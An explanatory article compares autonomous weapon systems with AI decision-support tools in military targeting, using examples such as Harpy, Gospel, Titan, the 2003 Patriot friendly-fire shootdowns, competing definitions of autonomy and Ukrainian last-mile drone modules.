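# Onboard autonomy and decision support in military AI, and the case of drone swarms

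## Kinds of military AI and the terms needed to compare them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to steering missiles. Much of the debate about AI in the use of force concerns two classes of system. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An AI-enabled decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to describe, predict or recommend, and leaves any action to a person.

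*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, gives examples of both. The Harpy, an Israeli missile that homes on radar signals, is an AWS. Its crew launches it into an area, where it finds a radar that fits its settings and dives on it without anyone approving that particular target. Gospel, a program that the Israeli military uses, is an AI-DSS. It combines drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike.

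A system's class determines when people expect a human check. With Gospel, they expect someone to check each target after the system proposes it and before the strike. With the Harpy, the check comes before launch, when someone judges whether every radar the missile is likely to find in the area is a lawful target. Rules, training and blame depend on when the check is expected, so a misclassified system may be checked at the wrong time or not at all.

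The wording of the definition of an AWS is fairly settled. The US Department of Defense defines the term in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's 2023 text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same sentence in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The directive's definitions have entered the mainstream debate outside the Pentagon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic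 and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

Neither definition of an AWS mentions AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that an AWS can work without AI and that some people count landmines as AWS. Militaries have used decision support software since the 1970s, starting with hand-written decision trees, and the "AI" in AI-DSS distinguishes the newer systems that learn from data. A weapon therefore counts as an AWS because of what it does, whatever technology it uses, whereas a system counts as an AI-DSS only if it both advises and uses AI.

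### What militaries use AI for

Wood and colleagues object to discussing "military AI" as if it were one technology, and list its applications by kind. The table below follows their list and adds each kind's class.

| Kind | Example | What the system does | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence processing | Primer's audio analysis | Picks out, translates and summarises Russian speech in intercepted audio | AI-DSS |
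| Target recommendation | Lavender (Israel) | Ranks people by a risk score inferred from phone, messaging and social-media data | AI-DSS |
| Last-mile autonomy | TAF Drones' "Last Mile module" (Ukraine) | Guides a drone over the final stretch when jamming cuts the radio link | AWS in some configurations |
| Full mission autonomy | Helsing's Centaur (Germany) | Flew a Gripen fighter in a test against a piloted one, with a supervising human on board | AWS, if armed and free to engage |
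| Swarms | Small-drone swarms in development | Coordinate several drones, so that what each does depends on the others | Disputed |
| Maintenance and logistics | PANDA (US Air Force) | Analyses aircraft data to predict maintenance needs | Outside both |
| Mission support | Airbus Auto'Mate | Guides drones into position for refuelling in flight | Outside both |
| Research and wargaming | GhostPlay (Germany) | Plays out drone attacks and air defence in simulation | Outside both |
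| Administration | GAMECHANGER (US) | Searches defence policy documents for rules that bear on a task | Outside both |

Much of the public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them, and information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues say they had to extrapolate where information was secret. The list is better evidence of the range of uses than of how well any one system works.

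Its point is that an objection to one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. A face-recognition tool such as Clearview AI's, which the company has offered to Ukraine, raises the danger of false matches between faces and of bias based on appearance. Primer's audio tool raises neither concern, but a poorly trained version might flag a harmless local idiom as suspicious. PANDA and similar tools may suffer from survivorship bias, because a lost aircraft often takes its data with it, so the software learns too little about the worst failures.

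The last four rows need a qualification. A mechanic acts on PANDA's predictions, so PANDA meets the plain definition of an AI-DSS. Blanchard and Bruun count logistics and maintenance among the uses of decision support, but leave them out of their comparison because the dispute is about force. Under this narrower definition, an AI-DSS is software that informs decisions about force, which excludes maintenance, logistics and administration. Automated refuelling is excluded for a different reason, which is that the machine itself acts, although it handles a fuel hose and doesn't apply force. It is an example of onboard autonomy, which means any function that a platform performs with its own sensors and computer. Only some onboard autonomy makes a platform an AWS.

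Software outside both classes can still cause harm. A language model that paraphrases military regulations may replace a legal term with a similar everyday word and so change what the rule permits. Besides AWS and decision support, the ICRC is concerned about a third application, cyber operations, which the table omits.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries organise attacks in a repeating sequence called the targeting cycle. National doctrines divide it differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases:

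1. Commanders set the goals of the effort.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the targets and attack them.
4. Analysts assess what the attack achieved.

AWS work only in phase 3. By then, people have already made some of the decisions the weapon depends on. Designers and planners choose the types of target in advance, and the weapon applies that choice to the particular objects it encounters.

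AI-DSS can in principle serve all four phases. In phase 2 they generate target lists, for example by looking for people whose daily habits resemble those of existing suspects. One American start-up has also advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a given target. In phase 3 the Israeli system "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when someone already chosen as a target arrives at a particular place. In phase 4 AI-DSS can help estimate battle damage. Blanchard and Bruun regard their use in phase 1 as mostly an aspiration so far, but say that wargames run with AI may indirectly shape a commander's goals.

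Phase 3 is thus the only phase where both classes operate, and the one where they are hardest to tell apart. The phases also overlap in practice. When staff add a target to the list while aircraft are already overhead, saying that AWS belong only to execution is less informative than it is for a strike planned over weeks.

Grand-Clément (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, classifies military AI by stage instead of by system. She lists 18 "upstream" tasks that come before the final selection and engagement of a target, and groups them under command and control, information management, logistics and training. These upstream tasks include target analysis, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian damage. She suggests that officials may find AI easier to accept in upstream tasks, perhaps because it is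 less visible there, although those tasks affect later ones. Her scheme helps show that much of the decision to kill may be made before any weapon is in the air, which the two classes can hide.

### Classifiers and their errors

Many systems in both classes depend on a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as thousands of images marked "tank" or "not tank". For a new image, it computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the image fits the category. The system reports a tank if the score *s* is at least as high as a set value *t*, called the confidence threshold (*s* ≥ *t*). The score is not necessarily a probability, and 0.9 can be read as "right nine times in ten" only if tests have confirmed this on data like those the system will process in use.

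A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of a tank where there is none, and a miss is a tank that goes unreported. Raising the threshold for reporting a tank reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better classifier or better sensor data can reduce both.

When targets are rare, a classifier can have a high accuracy figure even though most of its alarms are wrong. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and 20 of them are missile launchers. At a low threshold, the classifier flags 18 launchers and 5 per cent of the 980 other vehicles, which is 49. Nearly three quarters of its 67 alarms are wrong, although it classified 95 per cent of the other vehicles correctly. At a higher threshold, it flags 12 launchers and 5 other vehicles. Fewer than a third of the alarms are now wrong, but it misses eight launchers.

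An AWS compares its sensor data with a target profile, a generalised description of what it may attack. The profile can be as simple as a radar frequency or a heat signature, or it can be a trained image class. According to a Korean report, the algorithm in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile was trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these frames would make less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough. The comparison with film is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because developers probably chose the frames with care, and a classifier learns more from varied stills than from consecutive frames of one scene. But it does show that a large number of images proves little if their content is unknown.

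The same false positive has different consequences in an AWS and an AI-DSS. An AWS that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack it unless something stops the attack. If an AI-DSS makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Misses are also dangerous when the software is looking for civilians. If it overlooks a family in a building, the officer reading its output has a false reason to think the strike is safe and sees no alert to question.

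### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the human's role. A human is *in the loop* when they must approve each attack, *on the loop* when they can only stop it, and *out of the loop* when they can do neither. Decision support, by definition, keeps a human in the loop. AWS cover the other two roles. The American directive expressly includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapons need no further input to engage. The human's role can also change with a machine's settings. The American Patriot air-defence system leaves the engagement to its operator in manual mode, but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

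The phrases are more common in political statements than in rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in US defence policy and that the directive did not require one. The phrase has since entered US targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reporters reviewed an April 2026 revision for *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. The revision describes current systems as having a human in the loop and foresees others in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the terms above would class as having a human on the loop.

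Under the doctrine, a human in the loop "initiates" actions, which is more than approving what a machine has proposed. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two do not strictly conflict, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But a Patriot in auto-fire mode is consistent with the official's statement only if its software does not count as AI.

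### Three rules from the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, applies to any use of force, with or without AI. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three IHL rules that come up constantly in this debate.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

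Distinction is only partly a task for a classifier, because a soldier who is surrendering is now protected by law but has the same uniform and much the same heat signature as a moment before. Proportionality is even less suited to a classifier, because it requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. These are unlike quantities, and military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which no sensor on the weapon can measure.

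The classes differ in when people apply these rules. The user of an AWS judges distinction and proportionality before activating the weapon, and that judgement must remain correct until the weapon strikes. The longer the weapon searches and the busier the area, the more likely it is that a bus or a school class will enter the area before the strike. The user of an AI-DSS can judge at the moment of attack, using more recent information, but part of that information is the software's own output. Blanchard and Bruun find no general ban in IHL on relying on machines for such judgements, but they find wide agreement that this reliance is permitted only within limits.

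## What separates a weapon that acts from a system that advises

The Harpy and Gospel are easy to classify: nobody approves the Harpy's particular target, whereas a person has to approve each of Gospel's. Other systems are harder to place. There are four candidate tests for the dividing line:

1. where the software runs, on a weapon or vehicle or in a command post
2. which phase of the targeting cycle it serves
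3. whether a human act stands between its output and the use of force
4. whether the human choice concerns a particular target or a general type of target

The table applies them to three hard cases, two of which come in two versions.

| Case | Where the software runs | Phase | Human act before force | What the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, a targeting station on a truck | On the truck | Target identification | Yes | A particular target |
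| Recognition model that briefs an analyst | Usually a command post | Identification or execution | Yes | A particular target |
| The same model on a missile that searches an area | On the missile | Execution | Only the launch | A type of target |
| Patriot air defence, manual mode | In the battery's computer | Execution | Yes | A particular radar track |
| Patriot air defence, auto-fire mode | In the battery's computer | Execution | None needed | A type of radar track |

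### Location and phase

Titan (the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node) is a mobile ground station that the software company Palantir supplies to the US Army. According to DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*, Titan gathers images and signals from ground sensors, drones, aircraft and satellites, and its onboard AI turns them into target recommendations for long-range weapons. An analyst approves or denies each one. Approved targets go to units that can strike them, and a commander decides whether to attack. The Army has ten prototypes and has ordered eight more stations from Palantir and the arms maker Anduril, as Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026) also reported.

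Titan runs on a vehicle in the field, but it isn't an autonomous weapon, because it only passes targets to other units. The Army is also making Titan "vehicle agnostic" so that commanders can install it on a wider range of vehicles, but moving it from a heavy truck to a light one doesn't change who decides to fire.

A system can also be an AWS when the software that decides to fire is not on the weapon itself. Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, runs its engagement software in a computer on the ground, but it is an AWS in auto-fire mode. Onboard software keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link, which is a reason to build autonomy into a weapon, although nobody can intervene while the link is jammed. A designer can still make a weapon with onboard software wait for permission.

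The phase of the targeting cycle in which a system works is a more useful test, but only for ruling systems out. Autonomous weapon systems work only in the execution phase, so a program that serves only target identification or damage assessment isn't one. This puts Titan on the advisory side. The test doesn't separate Patriot's two modes, because both belong to execution. It is also weaker where phases overlap, and Titan may bring them closer together. An Army project manager credits it with drastically cutting the time from sensor to shooter.

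### The human act and the object of the choice

Patriot's two modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Hawley (2017) describes them in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system, much of it as a US Army psychologist. In manual mode, which he calls semi-automatic, the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it. In both modes, the radar and computer detect and classify objects, and the operator can abort a missile in flight. Switching from manual to automatic mode therefore changes Patriot from a system that advises into a weapon that acts.

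Installing a recognition model in a different system can change whether it advises or acts. The ICRC notes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that the same kind of target-recognition software could control a weapon or support a person's targeting decision. It considers an AI system that directly initiates an attack to be, in effect, an autonomous weapon system (AWS), even if its makers designed it as a decision aid.

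A model that finds tanks in images can be used in a command post or on a missile. In the command post, it draws a box around a tank, and an analyst decides whether to report it. On the missile, its output moves the fins. A gunner may pick out one tank and fire, so that the model only keeps the missile on that tank, or may release the missile over a valley, where it attacks the first tank it recognises. Nobody intervenes after launch in either case, so checking only for a human act after the model's output does not distinguish the two. The difference is that the gunner chose a particular tank in the first case and a type of object in the second.

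Blanchard and Bruun separate the two classes in much the same way: the user of an AI-DSS decides on a particular target, while the user of an AWS decides only on a type of target. This seems the best test of the four, though some cases are hard to classify. An officer who approves a list of 200 buildings with one click has formally chosen particular targets, but may know nothing about any of them except that the software listed it. The same is true of an operator who sees an aircraft only as a symbol assigned by a computer.

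### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot a substantial success against its main targets. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile, so even a very low error rate could produce a disaster.

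The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile matched the one Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, and they fired with only about a minute to decide.

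The inquiry found faults well beyond that minute:

- Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them very broad. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.
- The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
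- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably through a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

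The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it was in auto-fire. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament in a written statement that no single cause was to blame.

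According to these official accounts, people decided to fire at a particular target, so Patriot was acting as an adviser. But almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it. Hawley, however, implies that Patriot was already in automatic mode, in which case the crew's role was to stop the shot. The public record doesn't show which account is correct.

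Hawley also explains that the automatic mode suited the conditions badly because its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army came away with a confidence that Hawley considers unwarranted.

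After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's seeker to find, but it detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

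US Central Command described the order differently. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes passages in which two batteries had reported an incoming missile and the command centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, which makes the order sound like a decision to fire. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the investigation traced the shootdown to operators at the two batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this recommendation unjust. He is not neutral, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, but he led its human-factors work after the shootdowns, and his account explains how an order to get ready could cause a launch.

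If he is right, the case exposes a gap in the human-act test. A human act came between the computer's output and the use of force, and no missile would have launched without it. But the director did not know that he was starting an attack. An act is a decision to use force only if the person knows that force will follow.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The same equipment had now operated under three different arrangements within a short time. Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to argue that a system's function can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and operational command rather than on its intrinsic properties. In Iraq, changes in all three altered what a human had to do before a missile was fired. The mode switch and the standby launchers were matters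 of configuration, the permission to fire in self-defence was a rule of engagement, and the Air Force's decision was a matter of command.

### Direct and indirect harm

Blanchard and Bruun call harm direct when an autonomous weapon system (AWS) acts on its own error, and indirect when a person must first accept an error made by an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). They match safeguards to each kind of harm. For an AWS, developers and commanders limit the target types, area and duration of use beforehand, and may give a supervisor a way to stop the weapon. For an AI-DSS, the safeguard is a user who can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

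The protection from the indirect path depends on how many errors the person catches. Let *e* be the chance that the computer labels a friendly aircraft as hostile. In manual mode, the chance of a wrongful shot is *e* × *a*, where *a* is the share of wrong labels that the operator accepts. In auto-fire mode, it is *e* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of wrongful engagements that the operator stops. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If a manual operator accepts nine in ten wrong labels and an auto-fire supervisor stops one in ten wrongful engagements, both modes allow 0.9 wrongful shots per 1,000 friendly aircraft, so a friendly pilot faces the same risk in either mode even though the two belong to different classes.

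An automatic Patriot still differs from a manual one in that it fires if the operator freezes or runs out of time. Holding fire, as a manual Patriot does, protects friendly aircraft but may leave a city or a base open to an incoming missile. Hawley says that engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly, so running Patriot in manual mode all the time would not solve the problem. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. These two demands conflict, and the Board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time.

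An AI-DSS can cause indirect harm even when it works as designed. It is meant to reduce a confusing picture to what seems relevant, which requires leaving information out, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that this design choice alone can lead to harm. Speed adds to the danger, because if software lets a staff attack more targets in a day, there is less time to catch each error before the strike.

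### When approval is a reflex

Treating a system as advisory if a person has to approve the attack would settle most hard cases. This rule fits the wording of the definition, since an AWS engages "without further human intervention" and pressing a button is an intervention. It is also easy to verify, because an engineer can confirm that the weapon will not fire until someone presses the button.

Pressing the button may be all the person contributes. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an AI-DSS can become a "de facto" AWS when its operator passively approves what it recommends. Hawley similarly concluded from experience that an automated system is in effect fully automated when its crew is badly trained. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" over such systems, but he says that in practice this can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

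Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is one cause, and institutions can make it worse. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

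Approval rates alone do not show whether people are checking a program's nominations or approving them by reflex. Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets and 990 are correct. A perfect checker approves 990, and someone who checks nothing approves all 1,000, so the ten errors change the approval rate by only one percentage point. To detect reflexive approval, an evaluator has to plant known errors and see whether people catch them. After 2003 the Army moved in this direction by adding incidents like the shootdowns to its training and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley found that it had not made the training substantially longer.

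The shootdowns also suggest that an approval counts as a judgement only if the person has time, some information that does not come from the system being checked, and the knowledge that approving will start an attack. Refusal must also be a real option, which it hardly is for a crew that has learned to trust the computer and believes a missile is seconds away.

On paper, Titan meets part of this standard, because an analyst and then a commander must approve a target before a strike. Major Dell Barnes, an Army product manager, told reporters that there would always be a human "on the loop", but he also described the analyst as the approving authority for every target, which by the definitions used here puts the analyst in the loop. DefenseScoop instead takes his phrase to mean that the system can run by itself within set limits while an analyst may intervene. The two approvals are separate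 checks only if each person examines the target independently. Otherwise, the analyst may pass a doubtful target because the commander has the final say, and the commander may trust it because the analyst passed it.

The advisory label can be defended even when approval is a reflex. An officer who approves targets without looking has neglected a duty, and calling the system autonomous could give that officer an excuse. The words "de facto" in Blanchard and Bruun's phrase are compatible with this argument, because they describe what the system does in practice without denying that a person had the formal power to refuse. But reflexive approval does not protect the people under attack, so a military that relies on it should apply the safeguards it would require for an AWS.

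### Classifying the use or classifying the system

The functional approach classifies each use of a system. Blanchard and Bruun suggest asking under what conditions a system operates as a weapon or as an adviser, what its hardware and software allow, including any link to a weapon, and who may authorise what. Wood and colleagues similarly hold that one can rarely tell from the system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter more. This approach correctly classifies Patriot as an autonomous weapon system in auto-fire mode and an adviser in manual mode.

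The drawback of this approach is that no system keeps the same classification for long. Two engagement modes, two launcher states and two sets of rules already give eight combinations to test, without counting differences in the crew's training or whether its radio works. A swarm that reassigns tasks during a mission would add many more. Classification is also harder for outsiders, who can count missile batteries but cannot see how a switch is set, so a government could describe every disputed strike as manual.

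Institutions give each system a fixed class because testing and law need something definite to work on. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful to use. Blanchard and Bruun think this duty clearly covers AWS but find it less clear how far it covers AI-DSS. Someone therefore has to classify a system before any crew has chosen a mode, and a fixed class will sometimes be wrong. If officials class Patriot as decision support, they may never review auto-fire, but if they class it as an AWS, rules meant for unsupervised attacks also govern a mode in which an operator authorises every shot. Developers would also have a motive to market targeting software as advice if that spared them a legal review.

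A system's fixed class can also go out of date when its software hasn't changed. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect AI-DSS to fire-control systems, so that the AI automatically cues a weapon for its user. A new data link then makes software that reviewers cleared as an adviser part of a weapon. Titan has already exchanged data with the Army's prototype command network in an exercise in the Mojave desert. People still nominated and approved the targets, but automatic cueing would depend on the same kind of link.

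The two answers can be combined if reviewers classify a system by the most autonomous mode that its existing hardware, software and links permit, and commanders then apply the safeguards for the mode they actually use. Patriot would go through review as an AWS, and in manual mode its crews would also need time and outside information, as any user of decision support does. The classification would cover only what already exists because a programmer could connect almost any targeting software to a weapon, so a rule that covered every possible link would cover nearly all such software. This arrangement would still miss approval by reflex, which comes from training, workload and time pressure and does not appear in any technical specification.

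## Onboard autonomy in weapons

Whether a weapon counts as an AWS depends on its modes and links and on the definition reviewers apply. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The main proposals differ in how much a machine must be able to do to qualify. The broadest definitions include landmines, and the most demanding may exclude every weapon now in service.

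### Broad and demanding definitions

The US Defense Department and the ICRC both use the broad definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) applies this definition to mines, some loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target), and the automatic guns and interceptors that protect ships and tanks from incoming missiles. The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already chosen.

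American policy covers some weapons that fall outside its definition of an autonomous weapon system. The directive containing that definition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also applies to semi-autonomous functions and to armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. According to Just Security, writers routinely confuse these categories.

The British definition of 2017 was far more demanding, requiring an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Harpy does not meet this definition because it matches radar signals without understanding why a commander wants the radar destroyed. The same document stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that the drafters worded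 the definition to make that statement possible. In 2022 the ministry replaced the document with one whose definition is less strict but still narrower than the American one.

Lundgren and Wood direct most of their criticism at another demanding definition, Taddeo and Blanchard's from 2022. It describes an AWS as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and is deployed to exert kinetic force on a physical target. One objection is convincing. If the purpose of a deployment matters, an armed drone stops being an AWS whenever its commander sends it only to observe, even though the commander can switch it to attack in mid-flight.

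Their objection about learning is weaker, because Taddeo and Blanchard say only that an AWS "may" be able to rewrite its own rules in the field. The objection is that nobody could properly test such a weapon, so the definition makes every AWS unlawful. The definition does require that an AWS can change its internal state, but this is a much weaker requirement, which a missile arguably meets each time it updates its estimate of a target's position.

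The broad definition has faults too, according to Lundgren and Wood. Read literally, it covers combat dogs, and it leaves out an autonomous weapon that happens to be broken. They propose a base definition instead: a machine-based weapon system that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. Users then add qualifiers for the purpose at hand, such as:

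- the level of autonomy, and the functions that have it
- whether the designers meant the weapon to kill
- whether it targets people or objects
- whether it moves, and whether it belongs to a swarm
- whether it works by explosives, jamming, cyberattack or propaganda

The table applies the four wordings to three weapons. The verdicts follow from the wording, and some are open to dispute.

| Definition | Landmine | Harpy | Drone locked on to a tank its operator chose |
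|---|---|---|---|
| US and ICRC | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK, 2017 | No | No | No |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable, because "identify, select or attack" requires only one of the three |
| Lundgren and Wood, base | Depends on whether a pressure fuse "identifies" anything | Yes | No |

The qualifiers separate weapons that the base definition groups together. The Harpy, for example, is a mobile weapon against objects, and an anti-personnel mine is a fixed weapon against people. Lundgren and Wood leave most questions about what the law should restrict to a separate debate, but they consider weapons that keep learning in the field probably illegal to use and worth banning in advance. Under their method, a government could still choose qualifiers that exempt its own arsenal, much as they suspect the British drafters did.

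Other proposals would draw the boundary more widely. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system, which would bring some decision support under the rules for AWS. The government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons stayed closer to the American wording in their 2026 report, but applied it only to lethal systems.

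### An engagement from activation to attack

An AWS engagement has four steps once someone has activated the weapon.

1. **Sensing.** The weapon measures something in its surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, sound, weight or radio signals.
2. **Matching.** Its software compares the measurements with the target profile. A radar-seeking missile may check only the frequency and pattern of a signal, while an image classifier relies on its confidence threshold.
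3. **Tracking.** The weapon follows the matching object from one measurement to the next and predicts where it will be, so that it can steer towards it.
4. **Attack or abort.** The weapon strikes if the match holds. It breaks off if it loses the object, if a preset limit on time or area applies, or if a supervisor with a working link intervenes.

Before step 1, designers and planners write the target profile and set the threshold, and the commander chooses the area, the duration and sometimes the maximum number of strikes. The machine's operation then determines which object it attacks, when and where. According to the ICRC, users will probably not know any of these in advance.

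For this reason, the ICRC holds that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, although it acknowledges that others disagree. In its view, the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever and whenever it happens.

Limits on area and duration make this judgement easier because they reduce the number of objects that the weapon can misidentify as targets. Suppose a weapon wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 100 and passes *n* civilian vehicles before it finds a real target. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26 per cent for 30 vehicles and 70 per cent for 120. Real errors are seldom independent. A weapon that misidentifies one delivery van as an army truck will probably misidentify other vans of the same model, so the chance of a false match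 depends heavily on which vehicles are in the area.

### Examples from Harpy to Centaur

The Harpy chooses its particular target without human input, but its recognition task is fairly simple because it detects radars by their transmissions, and few other objects send out a similar signal. The ICRC lists military radars among objects that are military "by nature", so their status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. However, the signal doesn't show who is near the radar, so the weapon can't correct the mistake if a planner overlooked a school next door.

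South Korea's Cheongeom missile has to recognise images, which is difficult because a tank looks different from each side, at dusk, or half hidden behind a wall. Its developers trained it on 800,000 frames, but only tests on images they kept out of training could show how often it picks out the wrong object.

The Avengers team in Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a set of images for its own recognition software. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the set as including tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The team also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model, so the total number of frames is a poor guide to quality. The image set does not determine how Cheongeom is classed, because the missile acts as an autonomous weapon system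 only if it chooses the tank itself.

Ukrainian last-mile modules usually leave that choice to a person. A module is a small computer, sometimes with a camera, that workshops fit to a cheap drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes one that costs about $50 to $100. With another widely used system, the VGI-9, an attack proceeds as follows:

1. The pilot enters a PIN, which stops an enemy from using the targeting function of a captured drone.
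2. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, a cruise mode holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
3. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on to it.
4. The onboard software steers the drone into the target. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections to the aim point.

In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link and then struck what was probably a Russian tank. Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame, describes the strike in an article that Salon republished. The drone guided itself through the final stage, when nobody could influence it, just as no gunner can call back an artillery shell. The drone was still not an AWS under the ICRC's definition, because the operator had chosen the target.

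How long the drone flies alone still matters. McAuliffe mentions a module that takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. The makers of another kit, ZIR, say it can operate autonomously up to three kilometres away, which takes nearly two minutes at the same speed. A civilian car is much more likely to drive up to the target in two minutes than in 18 seconds.

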